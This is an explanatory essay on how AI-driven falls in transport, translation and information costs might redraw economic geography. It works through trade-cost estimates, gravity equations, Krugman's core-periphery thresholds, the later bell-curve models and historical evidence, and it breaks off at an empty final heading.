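# How AI-driven cuts in transport and coordination costs could redraw economic geography

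## What trade costs are, and which of them AI can cut

Economic geography is the study of where production takes place and why. People and firms cluster together. *Spatial economics* (Redding, 2024), a survey of the field, cites a United Nations projection that roughly two thirds of the world's population will live in cities by 2050. The cost of moving goods, people and information explains much of this clustering. If moving them cost nothing, a firm could serve any customer from anywhere, and its location would hardly matter. In practice these costs are large, and each time a technology such as the railway or the shipping container lowered them, some places grew and others lost trade.

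Artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the cost of trading over distance in two ways. Self-driving trucks and automated ports reduce the cost of moving goods. Translation, search and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) reduce the cost of moving information and decisions. Which regions gain, and whether economic power becomes more concentrated, depends a good deal on which costs fall and how large they were to begin with.

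### What stands between the factory and the buyer

Trade costs are everything that separates the producer's price from the price a buyer elsewhere pays. Freight is often a small part of them. In the 1990s, for example, a Barbie doll cost about $1 to produce and sold for about $10 in the United States, so transport, marketing, wholesaling and retailing together came to 900% of the production cost.

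The classic breakdown comes from Anderson and van Wincoop (2004), in *Trade Costs*, a survey that put the total for a typical rich country at 170% of the producer's price. The components multiply, because each one applies to a price that already includes the ones before it. Take a good that leaves a foreign factory at $100:

- Freight and insurance add 10.7%, and time in transit adds another 9%, which brings the price to about $121.
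- Crossing the border adds 44%, for about $174.
- Local distribution, meaning wholesalers and shops in the buyer's country, adds 55%, for about $270.

Nobody is invoiced for the time goods spend in transit, so the economist David Hummels estimated its cost from the choices shippers make between slow ships and fast planes. He found that each day in transit costs about 0.8% of the value of manufactured goods. In 1998, ocean cargo bound for the United States spent an average of 20 days at sea, while air cargo took about a day. By then, faster ships and the switch to air freight had cut the cost of time from 32% of the goods' value in 1950 to 9%.

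Tariffs, the taxes on imports, explain little of the 44% border cost. They averaged less than 5% in most rich countries at the time, and Anderson and van Wincoop put all policy barriers together at about 8%. They attributed 14% to the use of different currencies, 7% to language, 6% to the cost of information about distant buyers and sellers, and 3% to insecurity. They rightly called this split "extremely rough", because economists infer most of it from how much countries trade. The split has no separate figure for contracting, the cost of writing and enforcing an agreement with a distant partner, which the two economists thought nobody could measure directly.

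Local distribution is the largest component and varies widely by product, from 14% for electronic equipment in the United States to 216% for women's clothing. Domestic and imported chairs pass through the same warehouses and shops, so cheaper local distribution lowers the price of both without making buyers favour either. Cuts in the other components, by contrast, change who sells to whom.

These numbers are for rich countries in the 1990s, and trade costs are higher in poorer and more remote places. Transport costs for the median landlocked country were 55% higher than for the median coastal one.

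The World Trade Organization's newer Trade Cost Index covers 75 economies and 25 sectors from 1995 to 2022. WTO economists infer the cost of international trade by comparing how much countries sell abroad with how much they sell at home. In 2022, trading internationally cost on average three times as much as trading domestically. This figure is not directly comparable with Anderson and van Wincoop's much lower 74% for freight, time and the border, because the index includes services, agriculture and poorer economies. The WTO also cautions on its *Trends Over Time* page that the index is the output of a model, not an observed price.

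The index is more useful for comparisons. Most of the decline since 1995 came before the 2008 financial crisis. Costs fell most in services that sellers can deliver digitally, and hardly moved in agriculture. They also fell much faster in middle- and low-income economies than in high-income ones, but the least-developed countries still face costs about 50% above those of high-income economies. So there is still a lot to cut, especially in the poorest countries.

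The two estimates disagree about which component is largest. The WTO's *Determinants* page ranks transport and travel first for every income group, whereas the older breakdown puts border costs at twice transport costs. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how costs are labelled. The WTO measures transport partly by the distance between two countries, and distant countries also tend to have less familiar social customs and fewer personal ties. In *What separates us?*, Head and Mayer (2013) urged economists to look beyond tariffs and freight for what holds trade back, and stressed long-standing cultural differences. If they are right, some of the measured transport cost comes from unfamiliarity with the other country.

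### Which components AI can reach

The table lists AI applications and the component of trade costs each one affects. Many of these applications appear in the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025*, which surveys how firms use AI in trade.

| Cost component | Anderson and van Wincoop's estimate | AI applications |
|---|---|---|
| Freight | 10.7% | Self-driving trucks, automated ports, route planning, predicting when vehicles need repair |
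| Time | 9% | Live tracking of shipments, forecasts of bottlenecks and demand surges |
| Border rules | 8%, including tariffs | Classifying products for customs, filling in declarations, checking certificates |
| Language | 7% | Machine translation |
| Search and information | 6% | Matching buyers with suppliers, market research |
| Contracting | No separate figure | Drafting, reviewing and monitoring contracts |
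| Local distribution | 55% | Managing warehouses and stock |

AI can do little to reduce some trade costs. Governments set tariffs, and software can't lower them, although it can help a small exporter discover that a trade agreement already entitles it to a lower rate. AI also does little about the currency barrier, the largest item in the old border estimate. When WTO economists modelled the effect of AI on trade, they assumed, as an input to their model, that it would reduce compliance costs, language barriers, logistics delays, the cost of enforcing contracts and the effect of distance.

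Border rules deserve more attention than the 8% suggests. UNCTAD's *Invisible barriers are reshaping global trade* (2026) found that technical regulations, health requirements and certification cost exporters more than tariffs in 88% of cases. It estimated that better transparency alone could cut the costs of those rules by nearly 20%. Software that reads regulations might help by making the rules easier to find and understand. According to the OECD's *Continued progress on trade facilitation* (2025), simpler border procedures have already lowered trade costs by up to 5% over a decade, and ambitious further reform could save another 12 percentage points. Estimates of AI's benefit at the border should therefore count only the gains beyond what simpler procedures would achieve anyway.

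Firms expect the biggest savings in communication. In March 2025 the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce surveyed 158 businesses. Among those with fewer than 250 employees, 37% thought AI could cut their communication costs by more than half, while only 10% thought the same of logistics costs. The survey is small and records expectations, so it is weak evidence about outcomes, but it is a reason not to think of AI's effect on trade mainly in terms of transport.

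### From a cost to a volume of trade

Economists usually combine all the components into one number, the iceberg cost, written τ (tau). It is the number of units a seller must ship for one unit to arrive, as though part of the cargo melted on the way. A τ of 1 means there is no trade cost. If τ between two cities is 1.5, a workshop must send 150 chairs to deliver 100, and the missing 50 represent the freight, delay, paperwork and all other trade costs. A chair priced at $100 at the workshop then costs the buyer $150, so the trade cost is 50%.

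The iceberg model of trade costs, which economists credit to Paul Samuelson in 1954, lets them avoid modeling a shipping industry. But it assumes that the cost rises in proportion to the value of the goods, while real freight costs depend heavily on weight and bulk. In the 1990s, freight added less than 1% to the price of transport equipment entering the United States and 27% to the price of crude fertilizer.

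The link from cost to trade is the gravity equation, the regularity that trade between two places rises with their size and falls with the trade cost between them. In one line:

trade from A to B = G × (size of A) × (size of B) ÷ τ^ε

Here ε is the trade elasticity, the percentage by which trade rises when trade costs fall by one percent, and G covers everything else, including how costly it is for A and B to trade with other partners. Estimates that leave out those other costs can be badly misleading. In 1995 John McCallum used a simpler version of the equation that omitted them and found that Canadian provinces traded over 20 times as much with each other as with American states of similar size and distance. Anderson and van Wincoop object that the version he estimated doesn't follow from any theory, so his figure of 20 deserves little trust, though few economists doubt that the border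 matters.

*The elasticity of trade* (Simonovska and Waugh, 2014) uses prices and trade flows from 123 countries to estimate an elasticity of roughly four. At that value, a 10% fall in the delivered price multiplies trade by 1 ÷ 0.9⁴, or about 1.5. Other methods give smaller estimates. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) uses tariff changes and finds an elasticity of 0.76 at first and about 2 after seven to ten years. The same price fall would then raise trade by about 8% in the short run and 23% in the long run. Trade therefore responds slowly to lower trade costs, and the eventual size of the response is uncertain by a factor of about two.

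It would also be hard for any one technology to cut delivered prices by 10%. On Anderson and van Wincoop's figures, abolishing freight charges would barely do so. Halving them would raise trade by about 22% with an elasticity of four, or 10% with an elasticity of two. Halving language and information barriers together would raise it by 28% or 13%, respectively. The breakdown of trade costs behind these estimates is shaky, but they suggest that cheaper translation and search could matter for trade at least as much as cheaper trucking.

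### Why firms crowd together, and what drives them apart

Where factories locate as trade grows depends on a second set of forces, which would exist even if every region had the same soil, climate and harbours. Redding distinguishes "first-nature" geography, such as a river or a deep port, from "second-nature" geography, the location of people and firms relative to each other.

Agglomeration is the clustering of firms and workers in one place because each gains from the others being there. It starts with scale economies. A chair factory has to pay for its building and machines however many chairs it makes, so one big plant produces each chair more cheaply than ten small ones. If shipping is costly, a firm with only one plant puts it where most of its customers are. The workers it hires are customers too, and their spending makes the place more attractive to the next firm. Workers like to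 live where many goods are made because those goods cost them less there.

Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, gave three further reasons for firms to cluster. A specialised supplier, such as a varnish maker, can survive only where enough furniture makers buy from it. Workers and employers find each other more easily in a large pool, and a carpenter who loses one job can look for another nearby. People who work close together also pick up each other's methods.

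Crowding works against all this. It makes land and housing expensive, jams roads, lengthens commutes and helps disease spread. Some customers, such as farmers, cannot move to the centre, and a firm that locates near them escapes competition from firms in the city. A firm that keeps paying city rents must be getting something in return, usually higher productivity.

Clusters can outlast the reason they formed. Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin studied American towns that grew up at portages, where boatmen had to carry cargo overland around an obstacle in the river. Those towns lost their original advantage long ago, yet the sites still have more activity than one would otherwise expect. The evidence is mixed, though, because Donald Davis and David Weinstein found no sign that even the bombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War had permanently changed which cities were large.

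When τ falls, a chair factory in a crowded city might move to a town 500 kilometres away, where land costs less, and ship its chairs back to the city. It might equally stay where it is and undersell the small workshop that serves the town, because freight costs no longer protect the workshop as they did. Lower information costs can have either effect on services. With good machine translation, an accountant in a provincial town can take on clients in the capital, but the capital's largest accounting firm can also take on clients in the town. Lower trade costs weaken both the pull towards the centre and the pull away from it, and in Paul Krugman's 1991 core-periphery model the result depends on which weakens faster.

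## The core-periphery threshold: how cheaper transport can empty a region

In *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (1991), Krugman set out to explain why manufacturing gathers in a few regions and leaves the others with little besides farming, even when the regions start out alike. His model has two regions, east and west, with identical land and two kinds of people. Farmers grow food and don't move, and half of them live in each region. Workers make manufactured goods and move to whichever region offers the higher real wage (the wage adjusted for local prices). Everyone spends the same share of income, μ, on manufactures and the rest on food. Krugman chose his units so that μ is also the workers' share of the population. With μ = 0.3, 30% of people are workers and 70% are farmers.

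Each manufacturing firm makes one product, such as one design of chair, using a fixed amount of labour plus a constant amount per chair, which gives it scale economies. Buyers like variety but will switch designs if prices differ. The substitution elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how readily they switch. With σ = 4, a firm that raises its price by 1% sells about 4% fewer chairs. New firms enter until profits fall to zero. Food travels between the regions for free, while shipping manufactures incurs the iceberg cost τ. Krugman's equations use T, the fraction of a shipment that arrives, which equals 1/τ.

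Three forces determine where workers and firms go. If a few workers move from west to east and firms follow, firms in the larger eastern market save on transport and can pay higher wages (the home-market effect), and manufactures cost less there (the price-index effect). Both effects draw in more workers. The third force, competition for local customers, favors the west, because the few firms still there face little competition in selling to its farmers.

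The home-market effect implies that if spending on chairs in a region rises by 10%, chair production there should rise by more than 10%, because firms relocate to be near the buyers. Older trade theory predicts a rise of 10% at most. Redding (2009), in *The Empirics of New Economic Geography*, reports that Davis and Weinstein found the larger response in a number of industries, in Japanese regions and across rich countries. Other tests have supported it less, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trade and Geography* (2008), the background paper for Krugman's Nobel Prize, calls the evidence mixed.

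Which force is stronger depends on the transport cost, τ. Krugman computed real wages for μ = 0.3 and σ = 4 at two values of τ. At τ = 2, real wages are lower in the region with more workers, so workers move back to the other region. At τ ≈ 1.33, real wages are higher in the region with more workers, and it keeps growing until it has all of them.

### The firm that considers moving out

To find the dividing line, Krugman started from the end of this process. All manufacturing is already in the east, and one firm considers setting up in the west. If the move would pay, the concentration cannot last. Let v be the sales the firm would make in the west, divided by the sales it would need there to break even:

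v = ½ × T^(μσ) × [(1 + μ) × T^(σ−1) + (1 − μ) × T^(−(σ−1))]

Concentration holds if v is below 1. Each part of the formula describes a condition the firm would face after moving. The figures below use μ = 0.3, σ = 4 and a trade cost of 75% (τ = 1.75), with an eastern firm's total sales set to 1.

- **Customers in the east.** The east has all the workers and half the farmers, so it has (1 + μ)/2, or 65%, of all income. The firm must now ship to these customers, which makes its chairs 75% dearer to them. It keeps T³, about 19%, of the sales it had there, which comes to 0.12.
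- **Customers in the west.** They have the other 35% of income. Here the firm's rivals pay the trade cost and the firm does not, so it sells 5.4 times as much as an eastern firm would. That comes to 1.88.
- **Wages.** Workers in the west have to import every manufactured good except the firm's own, so the firm must pay them τ^μ times the eastern wage, or 18% more. Higher wages raise its prices, which loses it sales. They also raise its fixed costs, so it needs more sales to break even. Together these effects multiply the total by T^(μσ), about 0.51.

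Here v is (0.12 + 1.88) × 0.51, or about 1.02. The move is only just profitable, so industry would not stay concentrated in the east at a trade cost of 75%. At 67.5%, v is 0.96 and the move loses money.

Cheaper trade weakens both the east's pull on workers and the west's protection from eastern competition, but the protection weakens faster. When the trade cost falls from 75% to 60%, the firm's western sales fall by about a quarter, from 1.88 to 1.43, because imports from the east become more competitive. The extra wage the firm has to pay falls only from 18% to 15%.

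The exception is when σ × (1 − μ) is less than 1. Scale economies are then so strong, or manufactures take so large a share of spending, that no firm would leave the core however high transport costs were. In the example, σ × (1 − μ) is 2.8, so transport costs do matter.

### Two thresholds and three trade costs

The trade cost at which v equals 1 is the sustain point. In the example it is τ ≈ 1.73. Below it, full concentration holds itself in place once it exists, but an even spread of industry does not necessarily collapse there. That happens only at the break point, below which an even spread is unstable. Masahisa Fujita, Krugman and Anthony Venables give the formula in their book *The Spatial Economy* (1999):

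τ^(σ−1) = (ρ + μ)(1 + μ) ÷ [(ρ − μ)(1 − μ)], where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 4, ρ is 0.75 and the right-hand side is 4.33. Its cube root gives a break point of τ ≈ 1.63.

Now let trade costs fall in two equal steps, from 75% to 67.5% and then to 60%, with industry evenly spread at the start.

At 75%, an even spread is the only stable outcome. If some workers happen to move east, they earn less there and go back.

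At a trade cost of 67.5%, industry stays evenly spread because small disturbances still die out, though full concentration in either region has become possible. Solving the model at this cost gives a tipping point of about 85%, the share of industry one region would have to exceed before the rest followed. *Lecture 3. Core and Periphery*, a set of teaching notes on the model, describes five equilibria in this middle range. Three are stable (the even spread and full concentration in either region), and the other two are the tipping points between them.

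At 60%, the even spread is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. One extra firm in the east would start the cycle, which would continue until the west had no manufacturing left.

The west keeps its farmers, but its share of the population falls from 50% to 35%. The farmers now import every manufactured good, and although shipping is cheaper, their real income ends up about 8% lower than it was when trade costs were 75%. Everyone else, including the workers who left, gains about 5%. In this example, cutting trade costs harms about a third of the population. All of the harm comes from the second step, and the effects of the first step give very little indication of it.

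Krugman relied on numerical examples for part of this. Quaas and Lange (2004), in *Economic Geography and Urban Environmental Pollution*, later gave the first analytic proof that only an even spread or full concentration can occur in his model. Robert-Nicoud (2005), in *The structure of simple 'New Economic Geography' models (or, On identical twins)*, showed that the most widely used models of this family share one mathematical structure, whether firms cluster because workers migrate, firms buy from each other or capital builds up locally. Partly concentrated outcomes are unstable in all of them.

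The thresholds are much less certain than the logic behind them. In this model the trade elasticity equals σ − 1, so the long-run estimate of about 2 by Boehm and colleagues implies σ = 3, and Simonovska and Waugh's estimate of about 4 implies σ = 5. The table applies the two formulas to these values and to different manufacturing shares of spending.

| Manufacturing share (μ) | Substitution elasticity (σ) | Sustain point (trade cost) | Break point (trade cost) |
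|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 73% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 149% | 121% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 47% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 39% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 134% | 97% |

The break point is 121% with one published elasticity and 42% with the other, so nobody could use the model to predict the trade cost at which a particular region will tip. The manufacturing share, μ, matters as much, and it changes as countries grow. In *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024), the share depends on the economy's income level, and the effect of cheaper transport on regional gaps depends on subtle modelling assumptions. In effect, μ also covers everything that workers can make anywhere and sell at a distance. If machine translation lets accountants and designers sell to distant clients, some services would count towards μ, and the break point would rise. Industry could then tip into one region without any further fall in trade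 costs.

### Why putting the cost back may not bring industry back

Suppose trade costs have fallen to 60%, industry has moved east, and a new road toll then raises costs back to 67.5%. Industry was evenly spread at that cost before, but it now stays in the east because a firm that moved west would make only 96% of the sales it needed. Firms would begin to leave only if trade costs rose above 73%. Because the location of industry depends on past as well as current trade costs, which is called path dependence, a temporary dip below the break point can have a permanent effect.

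Which region becomes the core also depends on history. The two regions are identical in the model except that the east has a small head start when costs cross the threshold. If the west had been slightly ahead that year, it would have become the core.

The evidence for lock-in this strong is patchy. The bombed Japanese cities, which regained their old rank within 15 to 20 years, seem to count against it, but Redding gives several reasons why the bombing may have been a poor test. It was brief, while firms choose locations with the long run in mind. Roads and some buildings survived, and property rights tied owners to their old sites. The middle case above suggests another reason, since even a very large shock can fall short if a region needs 85% of industry before the rest follows. The division of Germany was a longer shock, lasting some forty years. Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf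 found that it moved the country's air hub from Berlin to Frankfurt, where the hub stayed after reunification.

Allen and Donaldson (2020), in *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, fitted a richer model to American data from 1800 to 2000 and simulated histories in which pairs of similar-sized places, such as Buffalo and Cincinnati, randomly swapped their productivity in 1900. A place that lost 10% of its population to bad luck that year was still about 4% smaller a century later. In longer simulations, the effects were permanent across much, but not all, of the range of their estimates. The effects of past shocks therefore seem to fade slowly in most places and may never fade in some. Full lock-in looks more plausible for a single activity, such as an airline hub, than for a whole city.

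How a region empties also depends on which workers can move. *When skilled and unskilled labor are mobile* (2023) treats the two groups separately. If unskilled workers mostly stay put, skilled workers concentrate gradually as trade costs fall and spread out again if costs rise. If unskilled workers are fairly mobile too, the concentration is sudden and hard to reverse, as in Krugman's model.

### Which premises fail in practice

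Krugman called his model "vastly oversimplified", and four of its assumptions do a lot of the work.

The core-periphery model assumes that workers move for any gain in real wages, however small. In the example, with all industry in the east, a worker who went west would earn about 1% less in real terms at a trade cost of 67.5%, and 2.4% less at 60%. Few people would leave their family and friends for a difference that small. Mobility is a better assumption within a country than between countries, but even there it overstates how readily people move. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded that migration responds to market size, but probably too locally to produce one core and one periphery across Europe. Where workers cannot move, firms can still cluster to be near their suppliers and business customers. Wages in the core then rise, which gives firms a reason to leave, and in some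 models very low trade costs spread industry out again.

Transport costs for farm goods appear to be at least as high as for manufactures, and this can cancel the home-market effect. Krugman assumed that food moves for free because otherwise a region that drew slightly ahead would suddenly have to import some, and the price of food there would jump. Fujita, Krugman and Venables later included transport costs in both sectors and let farm products differ between regions. Industry can still concentrate in that version, and a fall in the cost of moving food can trigger this. That matters for self-driving trucks because they can carry food as well as manufactures.

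Real economies have more than two regions, and those regions are not identical. Barbero and Zofío (2012), in *The multiregional core-periphery model*, compared regions arranged in a ring, where every region has the same access to the others, with regions arranged in a star, where one sits in the middle. In a star, industry cannot be spread evenly because the central region has an advantage from the start, so location matters more than a small head start. Distance also affects where industry goes when trade costs rise again. *Bifurcation mechanism at a sustain point of a long narrow economy* (2026) places many cities along a line. In one of its models, once trade costs rise past the sustain point, industry returns first to two smaller cities, each two steps from the centre, and not to the centre's immediate neighbours.

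The most serious omission is probably housing. In Krugman's model, every worker in the country can move to the core without pushing up rents. In practice rents do rise, and for someone who spends 30% of their income on housing, rents 8% higher in the core would cancel out the 2.4% real-wage gap. In Elhanan Helpman's 1998 model, which Redding uses in his work on cities, housing replaces immobile farmers as the force that spreads people out. Workers move until house prices make every inhabited region equally attractive, so a region that loses its appeal loses people and its housing becomes cheap. Other costs of crowding work in a similar way. When Quaas and Lange added local pollution to Krugman's model, they found a further outcome, more like a real country, in which most manufacturing gathers in one region and some stays in the other.

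### How far a freight cut moves τ

The steps from 75% to 60% were cuts in the whole trade cost, and freight is only part of that. By Anderson and van Wincoop's figures, freight, time and the border together add 74% to the price of a traded good, which is just above the sustain point in the example. Halving the freight charge would lower the total to 65%, and the even spread would survive. Freight would have to fall by almost two thirds to reach the break point.

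Halving the language and information barriers instead would bring the total to about 63%, almost exactly the break point. Doing both would bring it to 55%, well below it. On these numbers, a region could keep its industry with cheaper trucking alone, and perhaps with cheaper translation alone, but lose it with both. Forecasts that consider each technology separately would not show this.

But those are the costs of trade between countries, and workers seldom move freely across borders. Trade within a country involves no customs posts or currency changes. If domestic freight and time cost about as much as they do internationally, they come to roughly 21%, far below every break point in the table. Taken literally, the model implies that each country's footloose industry should already be in one region. It isn't, so housing costs, attachment to home and the advantages of particular places must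 be keeping much of it where it is. Whether cheaper trucking empties a region therefore depends at least as much on those forces as on τ.

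## Why very low trade costs can spread industry out again

In Krugman's 1991 model, industry that has gathered in the core never leaves, even when trade costs are close to zero, because workers follow the factories. Where workers can't follow, as across most national borders, rising wages in the core can drive firms out once trade costs are low enough. This pattern, in which falling trade costs first concentrate industry and later spread it out again, is called the bell curve.

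### Firms that buy from each other

*Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (Krugman and Venables, 1995) models two identical countries, North and South. Workers can switch between farming and manufacturing but can't emigrate. Industry clusters anyway, because manufacturers buy from each other. In the base case, half of a firm's costs go on goods from other manufacturers, such as the varnish and screws that a chair factory needs. A new factory in the North gives the other northern factories a nearby customer and supplier.

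When trade costs are very high, each country makes its own manufactures, and wages are the same in both.

Below a critical trade cost, this even split becomes unstable. If the North has a few more factories, its factories have cheaper inputs and more customers, so others join them. The South loses most or all of its industry. Its real wages fall because it now pays trade costs on most of the manufactures it buys. Northern real wages rise because fewer goods there carry trade costs and factories compete for workers.

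As trade costs approach zero, being near suppliers matters less and firms move south for the lower wages. Southern real wages rise. Northern real wages can rise or fall, since northern workers lose their wage premium but pay less for imports. In the base case, where consumers spend 60% of their income on manufactures, northern real wages end up falling, but not when that share is 70%.

The critical trade cost is 90% in the base case. The formula is the same as for the break point in the 1991 model, except that μ now stands for the share of firms' costs spent on manufactured inputs. The critical cost ranges from 25% to 358% in Krugman and Venables's table, so this model is no better than the earlier one at predicting when a particular country will tip.

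### What makes a factory leave the core

One of Krugman and Venables's simulations shows how falling trade costs can spread industry out again. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between product varieties, to 5 and let manufactured inputs make up 55% of firms' costs, with labour making up the rest. Between trade costs of 85% and 28%, all manufacturing in the model is in the North, and northern wages are 50% higher than southern ones. This wage gap gives a northern chair maker a reason to consider moving south.

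At a trade cost of 50%, the move would lose money. Southern workers cost a third less, which lowers the cost of making a chair by 17%. But the factory would have to bring in varnish and screws from the North, which raises the cost by 25%. Overall, each chair would cost about 4% more to make. The factory would have some shelter from northern competition in the southern market, but it would still sell only 88% of what it needs to break even.

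At a trade cost of 20%, lower wages still cut the cost of making chairs by 17%, while imported inputs add only 11%. The chairs are now 8% cheaper to make than in the North, and the factory would sell 16% more than it needs to break even. It moves, and others follow until the wage gap is too small to justify moving.

The table gives real wages in the same simulation, with both countries set to 100 just before the even split breaks down.

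| Trade cost | Where manufacturing is | Northern real wage | Southern real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108% | Split evenly | 100 | 100 |
| 85% | All in the North | 147 | 68 |
| 50% | All in the North | 147 | 77 |
| 28% | All in the North, about to spread | 147 | 84 |
| 0% | Location no longer matters | 136 | 136 |

The South loses about a third of its real income and recovers it only when trade is nearly free. The North ends 7% below its peak income, though still far better off than at the beginning. A northern tariff could prevent that loss. In another simulation, a 33% tariff on southern manufactures keeps northern wages higher than under free trade by holding back southern industry and keeping southern workers poorer.

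### Whether workers can follow, and where they can live

This account depends on the wage gap between north and south. Krugman and Venables assume that northern factories can hire farm workers at a constant wage until none are left. If consumers spend half their income or less on manufactures, the north never runs out of farm workers, and its wages never rise above the south's.

Puga (1996), in *The rise and fall of regional inequalities*, considered this assumption too strong. In his model, farms also need land, so the remaining farm workers become more productive as others leave, and factories have to pay more for each extra worker. Industry can then shift gradually, with some left in both regions. When trade costs are low, industry stays in the core if workers move there for the higher wages, because their migration closes the wage gap. If workers don't migrate, firms move to the lower-wage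 region instead, so the bell curve appears only in this case.

Puga compared regions of the European Union with American states. A quarter of the Union's citizens lived in regions where output per head was below 75% of the Union's average. Only Mississippi and West Virginia were below 75% of the American average, and they held less than 2% of the population. But manufacturing was more concentrated in America. The 14 states where it was densest had about half of the manufacturing jobs and 21% of the population, while the equivalent European regions had 45% of the population. We would expect this pattern if Americans move to where the jobs are and Europeans don't, but a comparison of only two economies is weak evidence.

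Puga adds that anything that prevents wage differences can also prevent the periphery from catching up. National pay agreements might do this within a country. Martin (2005) reports in *The geography of inequalities in Europe* that European integration brought countries closer together but not the regions inside them, and such agreements could be one reason. In France, production diverged between regions over twenty years while incomes became more equal, which suggests that transfers evened out incomes, rather than industry moving back.

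*The Size of Regions* (Helpman 1995) shows that housing can reverse the effect of trade costs, using a model in which scarce housing, rather than immobile farmers, spreads people out. When goods are expensive to ship, people put up with high rents to live where the goods are made. When shipping is cheap, they can buy the same goods anywhere, so they move to where housing costs less.

*Spatial Scale of Agglomeration and Dispersion* (Akamatsu, Mori and colleagues, 2019) derives the threshold for a version of this model. With σ = 4 and 20% of spending on housing, the formula gives a trade cost of 64%. Above that, people crowd into one region, and below it they spread out evenly. Krugman's example, which has the same σ, has a break point of 63%, but industry concentrates below it. A government relying on this model would expect a new road to help the periphery, while one relying on Krugman's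 would expect the opposite.

In Helpman's two-region model, industry can cluster only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between product varieties, times the share of income spent on housing is less than 1. If σ is 4 and people spend 30% of their income on housing, σ times the housing share is 1.2, so the regions stay equal at every trade cost.

### Between cities and around them

Real countries have both scarce housing and customers who can't move. Akamatsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of force that spread activity out. Local forces, such as high rents, push people to the edge of their own city. Global forces, such as competition for distant customers, keep cities apart.

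In one model, 16 identical regions lie around a circle and transport costs gradually fall. If the only force dispersing industry is global (competition between regions), as in Krugman's 1991 model, the number of centres drops from 16 to 8, then 4, 2 and finally 1, because cheaper transport lets each surviving centre sell further into its neighbours' markets. Some regions gain industry at one stage and lose all of it at the next. If the only dispersing force is local (crowding within a region), there is one centre from the start, and it gradually flattens out. With both forces, the centres become fewer and each of them spreads.

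Japan looks rather like this last case. Between 1970 and 2020 its motorways grew from 1,119 to 9,050 kilometres and its high-speed railways from 515 to 3,106. Over the same period, the 100 largest cities increased their share of the urban population by 19%, while the share of the rest fell by 17%. Peak population density in the average city also fell by 35%. However, transport was not the only thing that changed in Japan in those years. In addition, the number of centres in the simulation falls first and the remaining ones flatten later, whereas in Japan both happened at once.

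"Periphery" can mean the area around a large city or a smaller city far from it. Cheaper transport can make a village 30 kilometres from a large city grow and, for the same reason, make a smaller city 300 kilometres away shrink.

The distinction also matters for forecasts. Many quantitative models realistically give each person a taste for particular places, but Akamatsu and colleagues point out that this affects where people live much as scarce housing does. An economist who uses such a model has assumed some of the spreading before looking at any data.

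### When knowledge does or doesn't travel

Firms also cluster to learn from each other. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (Gaspar and Osawa, 2025) studies knowledge spillovers, the benefits that one researcher's ideas bring to others. In the model, researchers can move between two regions but other workers can't. A number *b* between 0 and 1 measures how much innovation in a region depends on the researchers who live there rather than on those in the other region.

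If *b* is above one half, knowledge mostly stays local, and industry that has concentrated never spreads out evenly again, however cheap trade becomes. If it is below one half, firms can do better in the smaller region at low trade costs, because they can use the larger region's ideas from there and face less crowding in research. The bell curve returns, for a different reason than in Krugman and Venables's model. (If *b* is very low, industry never concentrates in the first place.)

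The trade cost at which industry starts to spread out again is very sensitive to *b*. With the values used for most of Gaspar and Osawa's examples, their formulas imply that full concentration ends when trade costs fall to about 11% if *b* is 0.35, but not until they fall to about 3% if *b* is 0.45. Industry spreads out gradually if *b* is 0.33 and suddenly if it is 0.35.

Nobody can measure *b* that precisely, and the evidence Gaspar and Osawa review is indirect. Inventors cite nearby patents far more than distant ones, especially where the know-how is hard to write down. But even basic internet access increased citations between distant places, and major breakthroughs, which usually end up in patents and papers, travel further than routine improvements. Gaspar and Osawa see a long-run shift towards knowledge that travels. In a version of their model where cheaper trade itself makes ideas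 travel better, industry starts out concentrated and only ever spreads out.

### Two centuries of world history

Krugman and Venables jokingly gave their paper the working title "History of the World, Part I". Crafts and Venables (2003), in *Globalization in History*, developed the paper's idea further and compared it with two centuries of data.

In 1750, China and India produced more than half of the world's industrial output. Between 1830 and 1910, the real cost of ocean shipping fell by about two thirds, and the cost of inland transport fell even more. By 1913, western Europe and North America had about a fifth of the world's population and nearly three quarters of its industrial output. Industrial production in China and India fell in absolute terms and didn't regain its 1830s level until the 1930s. This may be the phase in which falling trade costs draw industry away from the periphery.

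Industry then spread, first to North America and later to Japan and other parts of East Asia, but not everywhere. Between 1950 and 1998, income per head rose from 20% to 75% of the American level in Japan and from 5% to 11% in China, but fell from 9% to 5% in Africa and from 27% to 21% in Latin America. China has since become the world's largest manufacturer, which fits the idea that very low trade costs can spread industry out better than any of these figures do.

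Crafts and Venables explain the unevenness with a many-country version of the model. If two poor countries start to industrialise together and one gets slightly ahead, suppliers and customers gather there and the other falls back. Venables (2005) writes in *New Economic Geography* that countries move from the poor club to the rich club "in sequence, rather than in parallel".

Krugman and Venables themselves thought it highly likely that other factors, such as changes in production technology, had mattered more than transport costs. Many economic historians attribute the differences to institutions such as secure property rights. Crafts and Venables don't dispute that institutions mattered, but think market size and market access did too.

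Richard Baldwin, in a comment printed with Crafts and Venables's chapter, objected that the magnitudes don't fit. British incomes in 1850 were more than four times Indian ones, and he calculated that for the location of industry alone to explain this, industrial workers would have to be 171 times as productive as other workers. The 171 looks like a slip, because it is the required difference in index points, with British income set at 100. The same data imply a ratio of about ten. A weaker version of his objection still holds, because in the simulation above, the northern real wage at a trade cost of 85% is 2.2 times the southern one, only half the ratio between British and Indian incomes.

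Baldwin's own explanation also includes economic growth. Ideas, like goods, were hard to move, so when industry gathered in the North, learning and innovation gathered there and growth took off. The South began to catch up in the late twentieth century, when ideas as well as goods became easier to move. If he is right, AI that helps people share know-how could matter more to poor regions than AI that drives trucks.

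The evidence within countries also does not fit a bell-shaped curve neatly. Martinez-Galarraga, Sanchis and Tirado studied regional incomes in France, Italy, Portugal and Spain from 1860 to 2010. Inequality between regions rose and then fell, consistent with the curve, but it has been rising again in recent decades.

### Does cheaper distance let poor regions catch up?

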